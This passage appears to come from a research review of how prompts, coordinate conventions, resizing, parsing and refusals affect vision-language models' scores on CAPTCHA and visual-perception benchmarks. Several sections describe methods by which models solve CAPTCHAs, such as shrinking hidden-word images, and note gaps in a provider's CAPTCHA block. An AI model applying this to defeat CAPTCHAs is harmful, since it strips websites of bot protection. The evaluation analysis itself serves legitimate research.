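The prompt helped most on the hardest task when measured by relative gain, most on the middle task when measured in points, and equally on all three when measured in log-odds. Relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score, so if "hard" means a low starting score, relative gain will tend to correlate with difficulty even when the prompt has the same effect on every task.

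The October table doesn't show the correlation clearly. The rank correlation between the seven types' starting scores and their relative gains is 0.46, and with only seven types it would need to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. hCaptcha has by far the largest gain but is only the fifth hardest type. The extra models in the revision, or a different measure of difficulty, may explain the stronger result.

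The two teams also tested different ranges of difficulty. All seven CAPTCHA-X types start below Wang and colleagues' 40% threshold, so Song and colleagues were mostly comparing hard types with slightly less hard ones, and had no type on which the average model already did well.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found similar gains. Its average rose by 6.9 points in Wang and colleagues' test (50.2% to 57.1%) and by 6.8 points on CAPTCHA-X (59.9% to 66.8%), or 0.28 and 0.29 in log-odds. The match is partly luck, since the puzzles and the prompt changes were different, and it depends on the 81% hCaptcha baseline being the correct one. But an evaluator who had only this model's averages would not see that the two studies conflict.

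Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain on hCaptcha is large on every scale: 42 points, a 55-fold increase, and 4.6 in log-odds. It looks more like GPT-5's rise from zero to half on Rotation_Match in Wang and colleagues' few-shot test than like the usual effect of a clearer instruction. Both cases suggest that a single obstacle can keep a score near zero, and that removing it raises the score much more than the averages would predict.

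Log-odds also have no finite value when the success rate is zero. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the test. Zero out of 11 becomes −3.1, and zero out of 300 becomes −6.4. For a type like Dice_Count, with 11 puzzles and no successes, log-odds can't distinguish a prompt that had no effect from one whose effect was too small to detect.

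### Models that reason without being asked

Some models tested in CAPTCHA-X, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason internally before they answer, so the coordinates-only prompt may have removed only their written reasoning. More recent tests suggest that asking such models for reasoning makes little difference on visual tasks, and that it makes many smaller open models perform worse.

Kancheti and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts lowered average accuracy by about 3% across a range of models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with a step-by-step prompt and 69.7% without one, while GPT-4o gained half a point with one. After the researchers replaced the pictures with a blank grey image and added "cannot determine" as an option, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when answering directly but only 43% when asked to reason. Written reasoning led it to describe things that weren't there,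 which matters for a model in the defender's role.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most careful test. On 2,850 two-option questions about position and depth, the instruction "Let's think step by step" significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it in one. One of the eight used its built-in thinking mode instead of the instruction. Part of the loss comes from a set of drawings in which the nearer shape is always larger, which models use as a shortcut when they answer directly. Without that set, accuracy falls in three models and rises in one.

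Zhang then tested whether the content of the reasoning or just the presence of extra text lowered scores, by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. When the filler sat directly before the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.3 points because the text changed which option letter it preferred. When he closed the model's turn after the filler, all eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their scores when answering directly. The harm from real reasoning therefore comes mainly from its content. Running the same control on CAPTCHA-X would show how much of the hCaptcha gain depends on actual reasoning.

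The content of the reasoning does harm because open models tend to rely on what they have already written. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs paired with left-or-right questions, which reversed the correct answers. Under direct prompts, mirroring changed accuracy, scored against the original answers, by an average of 70 points across seven models. The change was only 3 points when the prompt also included each model's earlier reasoning with its conclusion removed. The models followed that text even though they still had the image.

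Zhang also tested six frontier models on 576 deliberately difficult questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front, and excluded a few failed replies.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% | 3 | 14 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% | 3 | 4 |
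| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% | 35 | 43 |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 58 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% | 66 | 57 |

Only GPT-6-Astra shows a clear gain. Asking for reasoning corrected 14 of its wrong answers and made 3 of its right answers wrong (p = 0.013, exact McNemar test). The evidence is a little weaker than this p-value implies because the questions come in related groups. Zhang notes that between 52% and 100% of the answer-only calls, depending on the model and question set, already produced hidden reasoning, so the request mostly added visible reasoning.

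None of these questions requires coordinates as an answer, whereas most CAPTCHA-X puzzles do. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can give the coordinates of targets on computer screens. A reasoning prompt tailored to each spatial relation raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy there by 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 0.9 points on CAPTCHA-X, from 13.6% to 14.5%. The models with strong gains on CAPTCHA-X came from other families, and none was a frontier model from 2026.

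Evidence is more mixed for built-in thinking modes, which are a setting rather than a prompt. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that turning thinking on helped every model at every level of its visual puzzles, and that open models scored near chance with it off. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that thinking lowered scores on some tasks across 12 open models, including a fall from 29.2% to 20.2% on judging volume. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on their own CAPTCHAs at four thinking levels, and its score rose steadily at first but soon leveled off. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting solved 5.9% of their puzzles, and running the whole set cost about $3,122.

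## Right object, wrong coordinates

Many CAPTCHAs require a click, so the solver has to convert what it sees into coordinates. A model can pick out the right object and still get the coordinates wrong. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) gives several examples. The paper uses three types of CAPTCHA collected from live darknet sites. In the first, the solver clicks inside the only ring that has a gap. In the second, it rotates a disc cut from a picture until the disc lines up with its surroundings. In the third, it selects the squares of a 3-by-3 grid that contain insects.

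Fehrensen and Hubler used optimised prompts from the start because they believed Wang and colleagues had shown that direct prompts work badly on most types. Their August 2026 study therefore has no direct-prompt scores and can't show how much prompt choice affects results. It's more useful for showing what happened when they changed how the model delivered its answer.

| Model | Open ring | Rotation, give the angle | Rotation, choose a picture | Insects |
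| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 10% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 100% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 100% | 70% | 80% | 100% |

Each score comes from ten puzzles, so Gemini's 100% on open-ring puzzles is less certain than it looks. A model that solves 74% of them in the long run would get all ten right about one time in twenty. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers chose it because OpenAI's newer models no longer let users fix the temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

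In the open-ring task, a click counted if it fell within 30 pixels of the target. GPT-4o missed by an average of 105 pixels and Grok by 97, while Gemini's average was 2 to 4. (Grok's average is the same to a tenth of a pixel with reasoning on and off, which is odd for two separate runs.) The models also had to explain their answers. In one puzzle, Grok correctly wrote that the only open ring was a cyan one in the lower central area, but gave coordinates too far away to count. Fehrensen and Hubler write that this happened frequently but give no count.

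### Changing how the model answers

The researchers then gave the models a conventional image-processing program that finds the open ring and returns its centre. Every model scored 100%. This doesn't show that the weak models could identify the ring themselves, because a model could get that score by passing on the program's answer without using the picture. Fehrensen and Hubler nevertheless take the result as confirmation that these models could identify the ring and only lacked the coordinates. A program that returned the centres of all the rings, and left the model to choose one, would be a better test. For now, the explanations are the better evidence that the models identified the right ring.

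In the rotation puzzle, the models first had to give the clockwise turn as a multiple of 45 degrees. GPT-4o and Grok did no better than guessing among eight angles. Fehrensen and Hubler then had software turn the disc to all eight positions and asked the models to pick the picture that lined up. GPT-4o's score rose from 10% to 50%, and Grok's rose to 60% or 70%. Random guessing would average 12.5% in both versions and would get five or more out of ten right only about 0.4% of the time.

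The models received different images, already rotated by software, so this gain isn't a prompt effect. Fehrensen and Hubler conclude that models can recognise a correct alignment but struggle to rotate a picture mentally. Confusion about the direction of rotation could also explain part of the gain. A model that measured anticlockwise would answer 315 degrees when the right answer was 45, and choosing a picture removes that risk. Subtracting each original answer from 360 degrees and rescoring it would show whether this happened.

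The insect puzzle is the clearest case of a model locating the right object but giving the wrong answer. With reasoning off, Grok described an insect as being in the middle row on the left, which is square 4, but answered 5. It sometimes gave numbers such as 10, though the grid had only nine squares. With reasoning on and the same prompt, its score rose from 10% to 90%, and its one remaining error was mistaking a badly distorted dragonfly for a snake or worm. A net gain of eight puzzles out of ten is unlikely to be luck (p is between 0.008 and 0.02 on McNemar's test, depending on which puzzles changed result). Reasoning helped Grok turn a position into a square number, but it did not help with the open ring, where the answer had to be a precise point. GPT-4o, by contrast, numbered the squares correctly but failed to recognise two distorted insects.

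Gemini lost points in a different way, by overruling correct answers from the researchers' rotation program. The program solved all ten puzzles, and GPT-4o and Grok scored 100% by submitting its answers, while Gemini scored 80%. In one puzzle the best alignment was about 129 degrees, but the only valid answers were multiples of 45, so the program correctly proposed 135. Gemini detected the slight misalignment and chose 315, half a turn away. When the program reported the unrounded 129 degrees instead, Gemini accepted every proposal. According to Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, overruling the program lowered Gemini's score by a fifth. That is true compared with the program's score, but Gemini still did better with the program than alone, when it scored 50% or 70%.

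### Pixels, fractions and fixed scales

Models usually give positions in pixels from the top-left corner, as fractions of the image's width and height from 0 to 1, or on a fixed scale such as 0 to 1000. Gemini's format, described in Google's *Bounding box detection*, uses a 0-to-1000 scale and puts the vertical coordinate first, while most other models put the horizontal one first. *LookAnything* (2026), which tests whether models can tell where people are looking, therefore converted every model's answers to one scale and swapped Gemini's axes before scoring.

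Many services shrink a large picture before the model sees it, so pixel positions may refer to either the original or the shrunken version. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude returns positions in the shrunken version. On Anthropic's standard tier, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 1456 by 819, so each side shrinks to 0.758 of its original length.

Suppose the target in that screenshot is at (1500, 800). After shrinking, it is at about (1138, 607), and a model that locates it perfectly will return those coordinates. If the scorer compares them with the original position, the error is √(362² + 193²), or 410 pixels, and the answer fails. Dividing both coordinates by 0.758 would put the click on the target. The table gives the same correct location in five conventions, and the error each produces if the scorer expects pixels of the original.

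| Convention | Model's answer | Apparent error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels of the original picture | (1500, 800) | 0 pixels |
| Pixels of the shrunken picture | (1138, 607) | 410 pixels |
| 0 to 1000, horizontal first | (781, 741) | 721 pixels |
| 0 to 1000, vertical first | (741, 781) | 759 pixels |
| Fractions | (0.781, 0.741) | 1,699 pixels |

If an evaluation doesn't account for shrinking, the error grows with distance from the top-left corner. A target at (40, 30) would shift by only 12 pixels, within a 30-pixel tolerance, so a model with perfect aim would appear good at some puzzles and bad at others. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them and calls this the single most effective improvement. *GUI-Primitives* did this, resizing large screenshots to a known size and mapping the answers back.

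Fractional coordinates avoid the problem, since a point 78% of the way across a picture stays there when the picture is resized. Fehrensen and Hubler asked for fractions and named the horizontal and vertical values separately. Shrinking and swapped axes are therefore poor explanations for GPT-4o's and Grok's misses on the open ring. The most likely cause is imprecise pointing.

The coordinate convention a prompt asks for can greatly affect the score. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had models find every copy of a symbol in architectural drawings. When they asked Gemini 4 for pixel coordinates, it mixed pixels with the 0-to-1000 scale. Even when they guessed the scale separately for each answer, they could match only 53% of the symbols. They then changed only the two sentences about coordinates, to request the 0-to-1000 scale, and Gemini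 4 found 85%. An evaluator who had used only the pixel prompt could easily have blamed the lower score on Gemini's vision.

Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, found similar effects without asking models to write coordinates. On 200 photographs, a model chose which of nine places held a named object. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English ("top-left"), 59.5% when they were on a 0-to-999 scale and 20.0% when they were in pixels. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B tied with it in English but led by 39 points in pixels and trailed by 54.5 on the 0-to-999 scale. Of the two coordinate conventions, each model did better with the one its developers describe for it.

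Qwen2.5-VL seems to have treated the 0-to-999 numbers as pixels. On 53% of trials it picked the option that would have been nearest the object if the numbers were pixels, compared with about 12% by chance. GPT-4o did poorly in every convention, and its results for English and pixels did not differ significantly, which fits its poor aim in the Bern study. Choosing among nine places is much coarser than clicking on an icon, though, so these results don't measure click precision.

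### The click failures in COGNITION

Wang and colleagues scored clicks in pixels, with a small tolerance. They don't give the image sizes or mention converting the models' coordinates. They attribute the misses to the models' difficulty in turning a correct description into an exact position, but some clicks may have been correct in a coordinate convention that the scorer didn't expect.

Click_Order is the best candidate, because GPT-5 usually got the order of the icons right and failed only when it clicked. In the one example that Wang and colleagues measured, its clicks were about 40 to 300 pixels off. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, its service shrinks pictures for GPT-5 until the shorter side is at most 768 pixels, so a 1024 by 1024 picture would shrink to three-quarters of its size. If GPT-5 then gave coordinates in shrunken pixels, a perfect click would appear to miss by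 a quarter of the target's distance from the top-left corner. The error would be 40 pixels for an icon 160 pixels from the corner and 300 for one 1,200 pixels away, which matches the measured range. However, poor aim could produce the same range, and if the picture's shorter side was already 768 pixels or less, this limit would not have caused any shrinking.

The example from Place_Dot is harder to explain this way. The target was at (290, 235) and GPT-5 clicked at (565, 895), 715 pixels away. Shrinking the image would make both coordinates smaller by the same factor, but GPT-5's horizontal coordinate is 1.9 times too large and its vertical coordinate is 3.8 times too large. The click would fit a 0-to-1000 scale only if the image were about 513 by 263 pixels.

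GPT-5 also wrote that the path ended in the "lower central-left area". If its answer was in original pixels, the picture must have been at least 895 pixels tall, which puts the target in the top 27%. In that case, GPT-5 had followed the path to the wrong place, and its description was wrong too. If the picture was 513 by 263 pixels, the target would be near the bottom, and both the description and the click would be roughly right. Knowing the picture's size would settle which happened.

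The published coordinates for one Pick_Area puzzle are almost enough to tell whether GPT-5 chose the wrong region or used the wrong scale. It clicked at (660, 110), while the correct region ran from (200, 300) to (510, 500). If GPT-5 was using a 0-to-1000 scale, its click would fall within that region only if the picture was at least 2,727 pixels tall and no more than 773 wide. A picture that tall and narrow is unlikely, so GPT-5 probably chose the wrong region.

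A miss of several hundred pixels therefore shows that the submitted click would have failed, but not whether the model chose the wrong object, aimed badly or gave coordinates on another scale. Readers also need the picture's size to tell how large the miss was relative to the picture.

Rescoring Wang and colleagues' recorded answers would test this explanation directly. The conversion has to come from the picture sizes and the developer's published rules, because an evaluator free to choose two scale factors can move any single click onto its target. If most of the Click_Order misses became hits, the coordinate convention was the cause. If they remained misses, or if the service had never shrunk the pictures, the explanation would be wrong for that type.

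Rescoring a model's boxes on a different coordinate scale can raise its score or barely change it. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) rescored answers from Qwen3.5 models that had to draw boxes on medical images. Reading the same numbers on a 0 to 1000 scale instead of as pixels raised the 9B model's average overlap with the correct box from 1.0% to 13.1%, which is still poor. For a 4B model with thinking on, the overlap hardly moved, from 4.52% to 4.55%.

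Evaluators can also test how accurately a model locates objects separately from how well it recognises them. Shi and colleagues put a single black dot in a 1600 by 1000 pixel image and asked models for the coordinates of its centre. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave coordinates for a smaller version of the image, and once these were converted to the original size, it was never more than 2.3 pixels off. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 24 to 203 pixels.

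That result matters for the version of Select_Animal in which the solver clicks on the animal's eyes. Wang and colleagues allowed an error of only 15 pixels there, so a model with Gemini 2.5 Flash's aim would nearly always fail, whatever coordinate convention it used. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero, perhaps because its aim is also too poor. The 0-to-1000 scale is a weaker explanation, because Qwen3-VL solved 20% of these puzzles even though Shi and colleagues found that it also uses that scale when asked for pixels.

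The cause of a low score matters to websites as well as to evaluators. If models score low on a CAPTCHA type only because their coordinates are on a different scale, that CAPTCHA gives a site very little protection, because converting the coordinates takes simple arithmetic.

### Unreadable answers and refusals

A reply can score zero without containing a wrong answer, for example because it is malformed or empty. Evaluators differ on which replies they count as unparseable. *PointRL* (2026), which trains models to point at objects, counts a reply as unparseable if it lacks a single clear list of numeric points or if any point lies outside the picture. The second condition is risky in an evaluation because a point outside the picture often indicates that the model used the wrong scale. An answer of (781, 741) would be out of bounds in a picture 640 pixels wide, even if it was correct on a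 0-to-1000 scale.

A strict parser can discard many usable answers. In one set of tests, Shi and colleagues recovered points from malformed JSON in 20 of Qwen3-VL's 156 replies and in four of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. The evaluator's settings can also prevent usable answers. In Frontera Del Valle's first run on a commercial model, all ten replies were empty because he had limited the output to eight tokens and the model used them all for reasoning. In his photograph test, switching from English to pixels lowered Gemini's score by 15.5 points over all replies but by 11.1 points over readable ones, so more than a quarter of the apparent loss came from replies that his software couldn't read.

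An unreadable reply should count as a failure in the main score, because the system under test didn't give an answer. The evaluator should also report the number of unreadable replies and the score on readable replies alone. When an evaluation measures what an attacker could achieve, answers that simple software can recover should count as answers, since attackers write their own parsers.

Evaluators should count refusals separately. OpenAI states that its system blocks the submission of CAPTCHAs, yet GPT-5 and GPT-4o answered many of the stored puzzles in these two studies, so the block evidently doesn't catch every CAPTCHA picture. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fehrensen and Hubler report how many refusals they received. Evaluators should also distinguish refusals by the model from requests stopped by the service, because in the second case the picture may never have reached the model.

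A refusal counts as a failure when measuring the solve rate of a service as its provider offers it, but as a missing result when measuring the model's ability. Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 puzzles, gets 28 wrong and refuses 30. Its solve rate is 42%, and its accuracy on the puzzles it attempted is 60%. If it had attempted all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 72%. The 60% figure is a fair estimate of its ability only if the refused puzzles were about as hard as the rest.

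Refusals can also distort a comparison between prompts. If a second prompt cut refusals from 30 to 10, the solve rate would probably rise even if the model's perception of the pictures did not improve. Evaluators should therefore report the number of refusals under each prompt and compare accuracy on the puzzles that the model attempted under both.

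## Hidden text and colour plates that no tested prompt unlocked

Models also fail on pictures where the answer is a plain word, so coordinates can't be the cause. The Turing Eye Test, which Gao and colleagues first posted in July 2025 and revised for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 490 such pictures in four families:

- HiddenText (150 pictures): small images that together form a word when seen from a distance.
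- 3DCaptcha (150): characters on curved surfaces, rotated and drawn in perspective.
- ColorBlind (150): plates of coloured dots, like those in the Ishihara test for colour blindness, with extra dots in confusing colours.
- ChineseLigatures (40): several Chinese characters fused into one glyph.

The test covered 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On the first attempt, 13 solved nothing, while Gemini and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 each solved one fused glyph out of 40. Even with 32 attempts per picture, no model solved more than two pictures in any family, and none solved any 3DCaptcha.

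A score of zero out of 150 is consistent with a long-run success rate of up to about 2%. The 32 attempts narrow this range less than they appear to, because Gao and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, which makes repeated answers very similar.

In one failed Gemini transcript, the picture showed a castle on a cliff, with a word other than "castle" hidden in the arrangement. Gemini reported that it had checked flags and banners for text and found none, interpreted the question as being about the main subject, and answered "castle". A clearer question might have prevented that misreading but would not necessarily have helped Gemini find the hidden word.

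### Three solved examples

Gao and colleagues then gave three of the models three solved examples before each question. The largest gain was Gemini's on the fused characters, where it solved eight glyphs (20%) within 32 attempts, up from two (5%). McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on whether Gemini still solved the original two, and this was the best result of 12 comparisons. Seed-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained at most 2.5 percentage points in any family.

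Solved examples raised GPT-5's score on rotation CAPTCHAs from zero to half but did not help here. That failure is informative, though examples in picture form are a weak way to teach a model. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested models on finding the odd one out by shape or by colour, with examples showing which of the two mattered. Four examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 38.8% to 88.4% when described in text, but only from 45.2% to 63.6% when the same examples were shown as pictures.

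Some older open models barely use the example pictures in a prompt. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) replaced these pictures with black rectangles and kept the captions, and most of the seven models tested captioned new pictures about as well as before. The examples in the Turing Eye Test may therefore have shown the models what kind of answer to give, but not how to look at the images.

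Gao and colleagues don't compare different wordings of the question. They list chain-of-thought among the methods that barely help, but their main evidence is that models which reason by default, such as o1, also scored close to zero.

### Training one part at a time

To find out where the failure arises, Gao and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, and left the rest unchanged. The parts were the vision encoder, the language model and the adapter, a projection that connects them. These are the first-attempt scores.

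| Part trained | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole model | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Vision encoder and adapter | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

The model learned the task whenever training included the encoder and learned almost nothing otherwise. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Training the whole model includes training the encoder, yet it gave a lower ColorBlind score than training the encoder alone, so the details of a training run probably account for some of the variation.

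A language model might fail to learn because of a bad training setup. Gao and colleagues checked for this by training on three ordinary benchmarks for reading text, solving geometry problems and answering questions about simple scenes. Training error on these benchmarks fell by a similar amount whichever parts of the model they trained. On the Turing Eye Test, the runs that didn't train the encoder stopped improving early. The encoder's original output therefore probably didn't contain the hidden characters in a form that the language model could easily learn to use.

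In one partial exception, training only the language model raised the ColorBlind score within 32 attempts from 1.3% to 14.0%. Some colour information may have been reaching the language model all along. But the gain could also come from guessing, because training teaches a model which answers are common, and 32 guesses from a short list of characters will sometimes include the right one.

The model scored 86.7% on HiddenText after training on labelled examples, so the score doesn't show that the original model could already read hidden words. A network that had never seen a letter could also learn to read letters this way. The gains didn't carry over to tasks in a different visual style. Component training can help locate an obstacle, but it can't show that a better prompt would have removed it.

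### Can reasoning recover what the encoder lost?

Gao and colleagues offer a general argument for why prompts and written reasoning fail on such pictures. It has four premises:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a fixed set of features without knowing the question.
2. The projection into the language model preserves differences in meaning but compresses differences in geometry, so two pictures with the same content and different layouts end up close together.
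3. If two pictures with different correct answers end up identical, no later step can answer both correctly.
4. Written reasoning works only with what came through the projection.

They conclude that more reasoning can't restore the lost detail. They formalize this by bounding the prediction error at L × (ε_enc + ε_proj), where ε_enc is the gap between the encoder's output and an ideal representation for the task, ε_proj is what the projection loses, and L is a constant for how strongly the answer depends on the representation. Because this is an upper bound, it can't show that the error is large, so they rely on the third premise for that.

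The second premise is that pictures end up close together, but the third requires them to be identical. A language model could in principle learn to use a small remaining difference.

Gao and colleagues' own training results also count against blaming the projection. When they trained only the encoder, leaving the projection and the language model unchanged, the model read 94.0% of the 3D characters. The original projection can therefore carry enough information to name the characters, but the original encoder did not give it a suitable output. Gao and colleagues could reply that the trained encoder now recognises the characters itself and passes them on as if they were ordinary text. That would fit their proposal that visual reasoning should happen before the projection, but it would put the original loss in ε_enc rather than ε_proj.

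### Smaller pictures, higher scores

Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy on HiddenText rose when they shrank the pictures, without any training, even though the argument implies that the original model can't find the hidden word however long it reasons.

Li, Cai and Wang (2025) give much fuller evidence in *SemVink*. They tested 11 models with several prompts on 112 pictures they had made with an image generator, half hiding a word and half hiding an object such as a face or a cat. The table gives the range of scores across models and both kinds of picture.

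| What the model received | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A direct question about hidden content | 0% | 5.4% |
| A question that named the hidden content | 0% | 10.7% |
| An instruction to zoom and adjust contrast | 0% | 5.4% |
| Solved examples | 0% | 5.4% |
| The picture shrunk to 32–128 pixels | 91.1% | 100% |

Even when the question named the answer, which is about as much help as a prompt can give, no model scored above 10.7%. Shrinking the picture changes the visual tokens, but an instruction to zoom out doesn't unless the model has an image tool. If each token is 28 pixels wide, as is typical, a hidden letter 300 pixels wide spans about 11 tokens. At a tenth of the size, it fits into one or two.

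The scores for shrunken pictures may be somewhat too high. Li and colleagues asked the direct question first and, when it failed, asked again, naming the hidden content. If they counted successes from the second round, a model could score by agreeing that the word was there. Questions naming words that weren't in the picture would have revealed this. But models rarely agreed when the pictures were full size, so a general habit of saying yes can't explain a jump of 80 points or more. They also chose the size range after trying one picture on five models, and they don't state whether they tested each picture at one size or several. Their abstract gives an accuracy above 99%, but the scores for individual models average about 98%.

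They attribute the failure at full size to redundant visual tokens. They counted about 1,000 near-identical tokens in large pictures and about 10 in small ones, but much of that drop occurs because small pictures have fewer tokens overall. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1,024-by-1,024 picture produces about 1,300 tokens and a 128-by-128 picture only about 20.

It is still unclear whether the size of the picture matters or the loss of fine detail. When Gao and colleagues shrank pictures and then enlarged them again, which blurs them but restores the original size, accuracy fell. That suggests the hidden letters have to be small. But LLaVA-v1.5, which Li and colleagues tested, resizes every picture to a fixed size before encoding it, so a tiny picture reaches its encoder enlarged and blurred. It still found 91.1% of the hidden words and 98.2% of the objects. Changing brightness and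 contrast almost always failed, although Li and colleagues report that test for only one picture.

"Blindness", Gao and colleagues' term, is too strong for the models' failure on hidden words. The models can read the word when the picture is shrunk, but no tested prompt helped them read it at full size. A hidden-word CAPTCHA that only works at full size therefore offers a website very little protection, because anyone can shrink the picture. Gao and colleagues report the resolution test only for HiddenText, so the colour plates and 3D characters could still be beyond the original models at any size.

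### Reading the encoder directly

Computing an answer from the encoder's features without a language model is a more direct way to find out what those features contain than component training. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this for six visual tasks and compared the results with the answers of complete models built on the same frozen encoders.

In one task, one photograph has a marked point, and a second photograph of the same scene, in different light or from a different angle, has four points labelled A to D. The readout compares the encoder's features at the marked point with those at each of the four points and picks the most similar. The complete model gets the same pictures and has to name the letter of the matching point. Fu and colleagues also ran the complete model with a blank picture to see what it would answer without the photographs. The table shows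 their results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without text.

| Task | Readout from encoder | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a point in the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
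| Match an art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On the first task, the encoder's output was enough to get 81.9% of answers right, while the complete model did worse than random guessing among four options. It distributed its answers much as it did with a blank picture, which suggests it was mostly following a preference for certain letters. The gap was smaller with CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures with captions, but still large (53.2% against 18.1%). Three widely used open models of the time showed the same general pattern.

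The readout is given the positions of the marked points, whereas the complete model has to find the points and read their labels before it can compare anything. Some of the gap may therefore come from locating the markers. The nearer-object task also isn't a pure readout, because Fu and colleagues trained an extra module to estimate depth. The other five tasks needed no training.

Fu and colleagues tested prompts more thoroughly than most. They put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the question and adjusted them on 1,000 solved examples while keeping the model frozen. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, so they can encode instructions that nobody could write. Scores rose only slightly and stopped improving after one to five vectors. Fu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the prompt is not the bottleneck. That is reasonable for these models, although a search with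 1,000 examples can miss a good prompt.

They then traced the visual information through the model. On the tasks they checked, readouts generally worked about as well after the projection and in most of the language model's layers as at the start, though some dropped sharply in the last layer. When they trained each part separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters, training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

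In the Turing Eye Test, training the encoder helped and training the language model didn't, whereas in Fu and colleagues' tasks, training the language model worked better than training the encoder. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. An encoder can represent a point on a building well enough to match it across two photographs and still fail to represent a word made of hundreds of small objects. The models and training methods also differed, so it would be a mistake to generalise either result to all visual failures. A fairer comparison would test whether a small classifier can read the Turing Eye Test pictures from the untouched encoder's features. If it could identify the colour-plate characters, the problem there would be that the language model fails to use information the encoder already provides.

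Prompting did very little in both studies, even though the apparent causes were opposite. A failed prompt search is therefore poor evidence that a model can't see something. The information may be present in the model but unused. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) also found that models often encoded the relevant part of the picture even when they answered wrongly, and that highlighting that part raised accuracy without any training.

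Evaluators can't inspect the encoders of closed models, but they can use the models' answers to infer roughly why they fail. *See, Think, Use* (2026) sorts wrong answers with two extra questions. The first asks the model to draw a box around every object relevant to the original question. The second replaces the picture with a correct written description. Wrong boxes count as a failure to see, and correct boxes with a wrong answer from the description count as a failure to reason. If the model passes both tests but still gets the original question wrong, it saw the objects but didn't use them. Models that place boxes inaccurately may fail the first question even when they recognise the object.

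### Newer models

The models in the Turing Eye Test are now old, and more recent ones do much better on some visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November 2026 on 2,876 short questions that three people had each answered correctly without help. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% within three attempts. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest of any model. It solved 65.4% of the questions about colour, compared with 37.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

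These percentages overstate how often the models fail on easy visual questions, because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already answered reliably. They also kept the prompts fixed, so the 27.5% score on counting doesn't show how much a better prompt would help. Some models received resized pictures and others the originals. Because size mattered so much for hidden words, the ranking of models could partly reflect this difference, and Su and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as a test of resizing.

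*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. In one picture question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when the score required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants.

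Independent errors would produce a drop of about that size, since a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get four answers in a row right 85% to 92% of the time. The same five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so their remaining errors are occasional failures at tasks they can do. On the Turing Eye Test, by contrast, 32 tries produced almost no correct answers.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. More reasoning helped far less on perception questions than on text and symbols, which supports Gao and colleagues' view that written reasoning does little to correct errors of perception. This result doesn't show where in the model those errors arise. The 73% figure also depends partly on how many picture questions the exam contains. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models from the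 first half of 2026 had got wrong in four tries, so the exam was more likely to include material that was difficult for those models.

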